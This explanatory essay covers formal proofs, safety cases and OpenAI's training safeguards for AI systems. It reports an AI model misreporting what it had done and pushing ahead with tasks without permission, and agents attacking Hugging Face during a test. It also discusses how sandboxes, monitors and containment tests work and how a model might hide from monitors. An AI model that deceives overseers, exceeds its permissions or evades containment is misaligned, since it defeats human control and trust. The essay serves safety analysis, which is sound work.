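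This reply works best where engineers can list the possible outcomes and a safe fallback exists. An aircraft's turning rate has physical limits, but what a person might do after reading an agent's email has no similar limit, and a model that allowed for every possible response would rarely support a useful proof. Dickson's objection is therefore much stronger against a guarantee that an agent will never contribute to a disaster than against a guarantee about aircraft separation.

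Quinn Dougherty makes a narrower case for using formal methods to secure the infrastructure that AI systems run on. Engineers can specify a kernel, a permission checker or a network filter without modelling society. Dickson's point about physical devices still applies, since the processor has to behave as its model predicts, but the model is much smaller. The proofs about seL4 and Cedar are of this narrower kind.

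Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple, to develop the broader approach. Its original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to check the actions of other AI systems in particular settings, such as energy networks.

### Putting the evidence into a safety case

A developer can combine proofs and test results in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Littlewood and Rushby explain that such a case begins with the losses to be avoided and a tolerable rate for each. The argument then divides the claims about these losses into smaller ones, until each has evidence to support it.

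For the payment agent, the main claim might be that at most one task in 50,000 leads to a large unapproved payment. That matches the bound of 2 × 10^-5, and would need support of several kinds:

- The specification says what the company means. Finance staff review it and try it on past invoices, including ones that went wrong.
- The gate meets the specification. The evidence is the proof, with a list of its assumptions.
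- The deployed program is the one that the proof covers. Engineers check the compiled program and its configuration.
- No payment can bypass the gate. A red team looks for other routes to the bank.
- The agent seldom requests a bad payment. Testers run it on a random sample of realistic tasks.

A gap in one kind of evidence is hard to fill with another. For example, suppose the agent has a second route to the bank that bypasses the gate. More tests of the agent would not reveal that route if the agent never needed to use it, and a better proof of the gate would not close it.

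### What OpenAI asks for

In September 2026, OpenAI adopted the language of safety cases in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns high scores. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power would be difficult. The guidelines cover only the reinforcement-learning stage of training, not deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

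The safeguards fall into three groups: training the model to behave as intended, containing it and monitoring it. To test containment, developers repeatedly have saved versions of the model attack the sandbox (the isolated environment where it trains) and the computers that host it. They also attack any service the model could reach, such as a store of copied web pages. For monitoring, OpenAI wants a system that catches a high share of known kinds of misbehaviour, and it wants training to pause automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.

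卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that OpenAI also requires a dissent report, in which another member of staff looks for holes in the safety case and independently assesses the risk. The training team must answer the report. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must immediately start a plan to pause every affected run.

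Both accounts rely on tests, monitoring and human review for evidence, and neither mentions formal proof. OpenAI's guidelines thus appear closer to the penetration-testing half of the Common Criteria than to the standard as a whole. A proof would fit most naturally into containment, where it could show, for example, that the network filter around a sandbox never forwards a request to the open internet.

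The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the full list would greatly improve on current practice but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI system. He worries about the reliance on listing risks. A monitor that catches every listed kind of misbehaviour may still miss a new one.

By November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as part of its process. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model in research needs a safety review before employees can use it, and another before its public release. During research, OpenAI surrounds models with sandboxes, virtual machines and network barriers that cut them off from the internet, and has teams of its strongest models continuously try to get out. OpenAI also says that the July attack on Hugging Face, which its own agents carried out during a test, showed why nobody should rely on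 sandboxing alone.

Several layers are safer than one, but their failure rates can't simply be multiplied. A model that can find a hole in a sandbox may also be better at hiding its actions from a monitor, so the two layers could fail on the same occasions, like two reactor systems that miss the same hard emergencies. The multiplication that Littlewood and Rushby justify would apply if one layer were a simple barrier that could credibly be perfect, provided that it prevented the same harm as the other layers.

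Test results can be enough to decide against deployment. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and would push ahead with tasks without asking permission. A proof about a control would not have made the model honest with its users.

A decision to deploy needs broader evidence. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors to examine its models and safeguards, as a complement to its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the claims that Apollo will assess:

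- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and red teaming do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims are difficult to prove formally because nobody has a precise definition of subversion that a verifier could apply to a language model. A proof could still support part of the third claim by showing that the logging system records every tool call and that no agent can alter the record. Apollo would then have to read the record and judge whether any call was an attempt at subversion.
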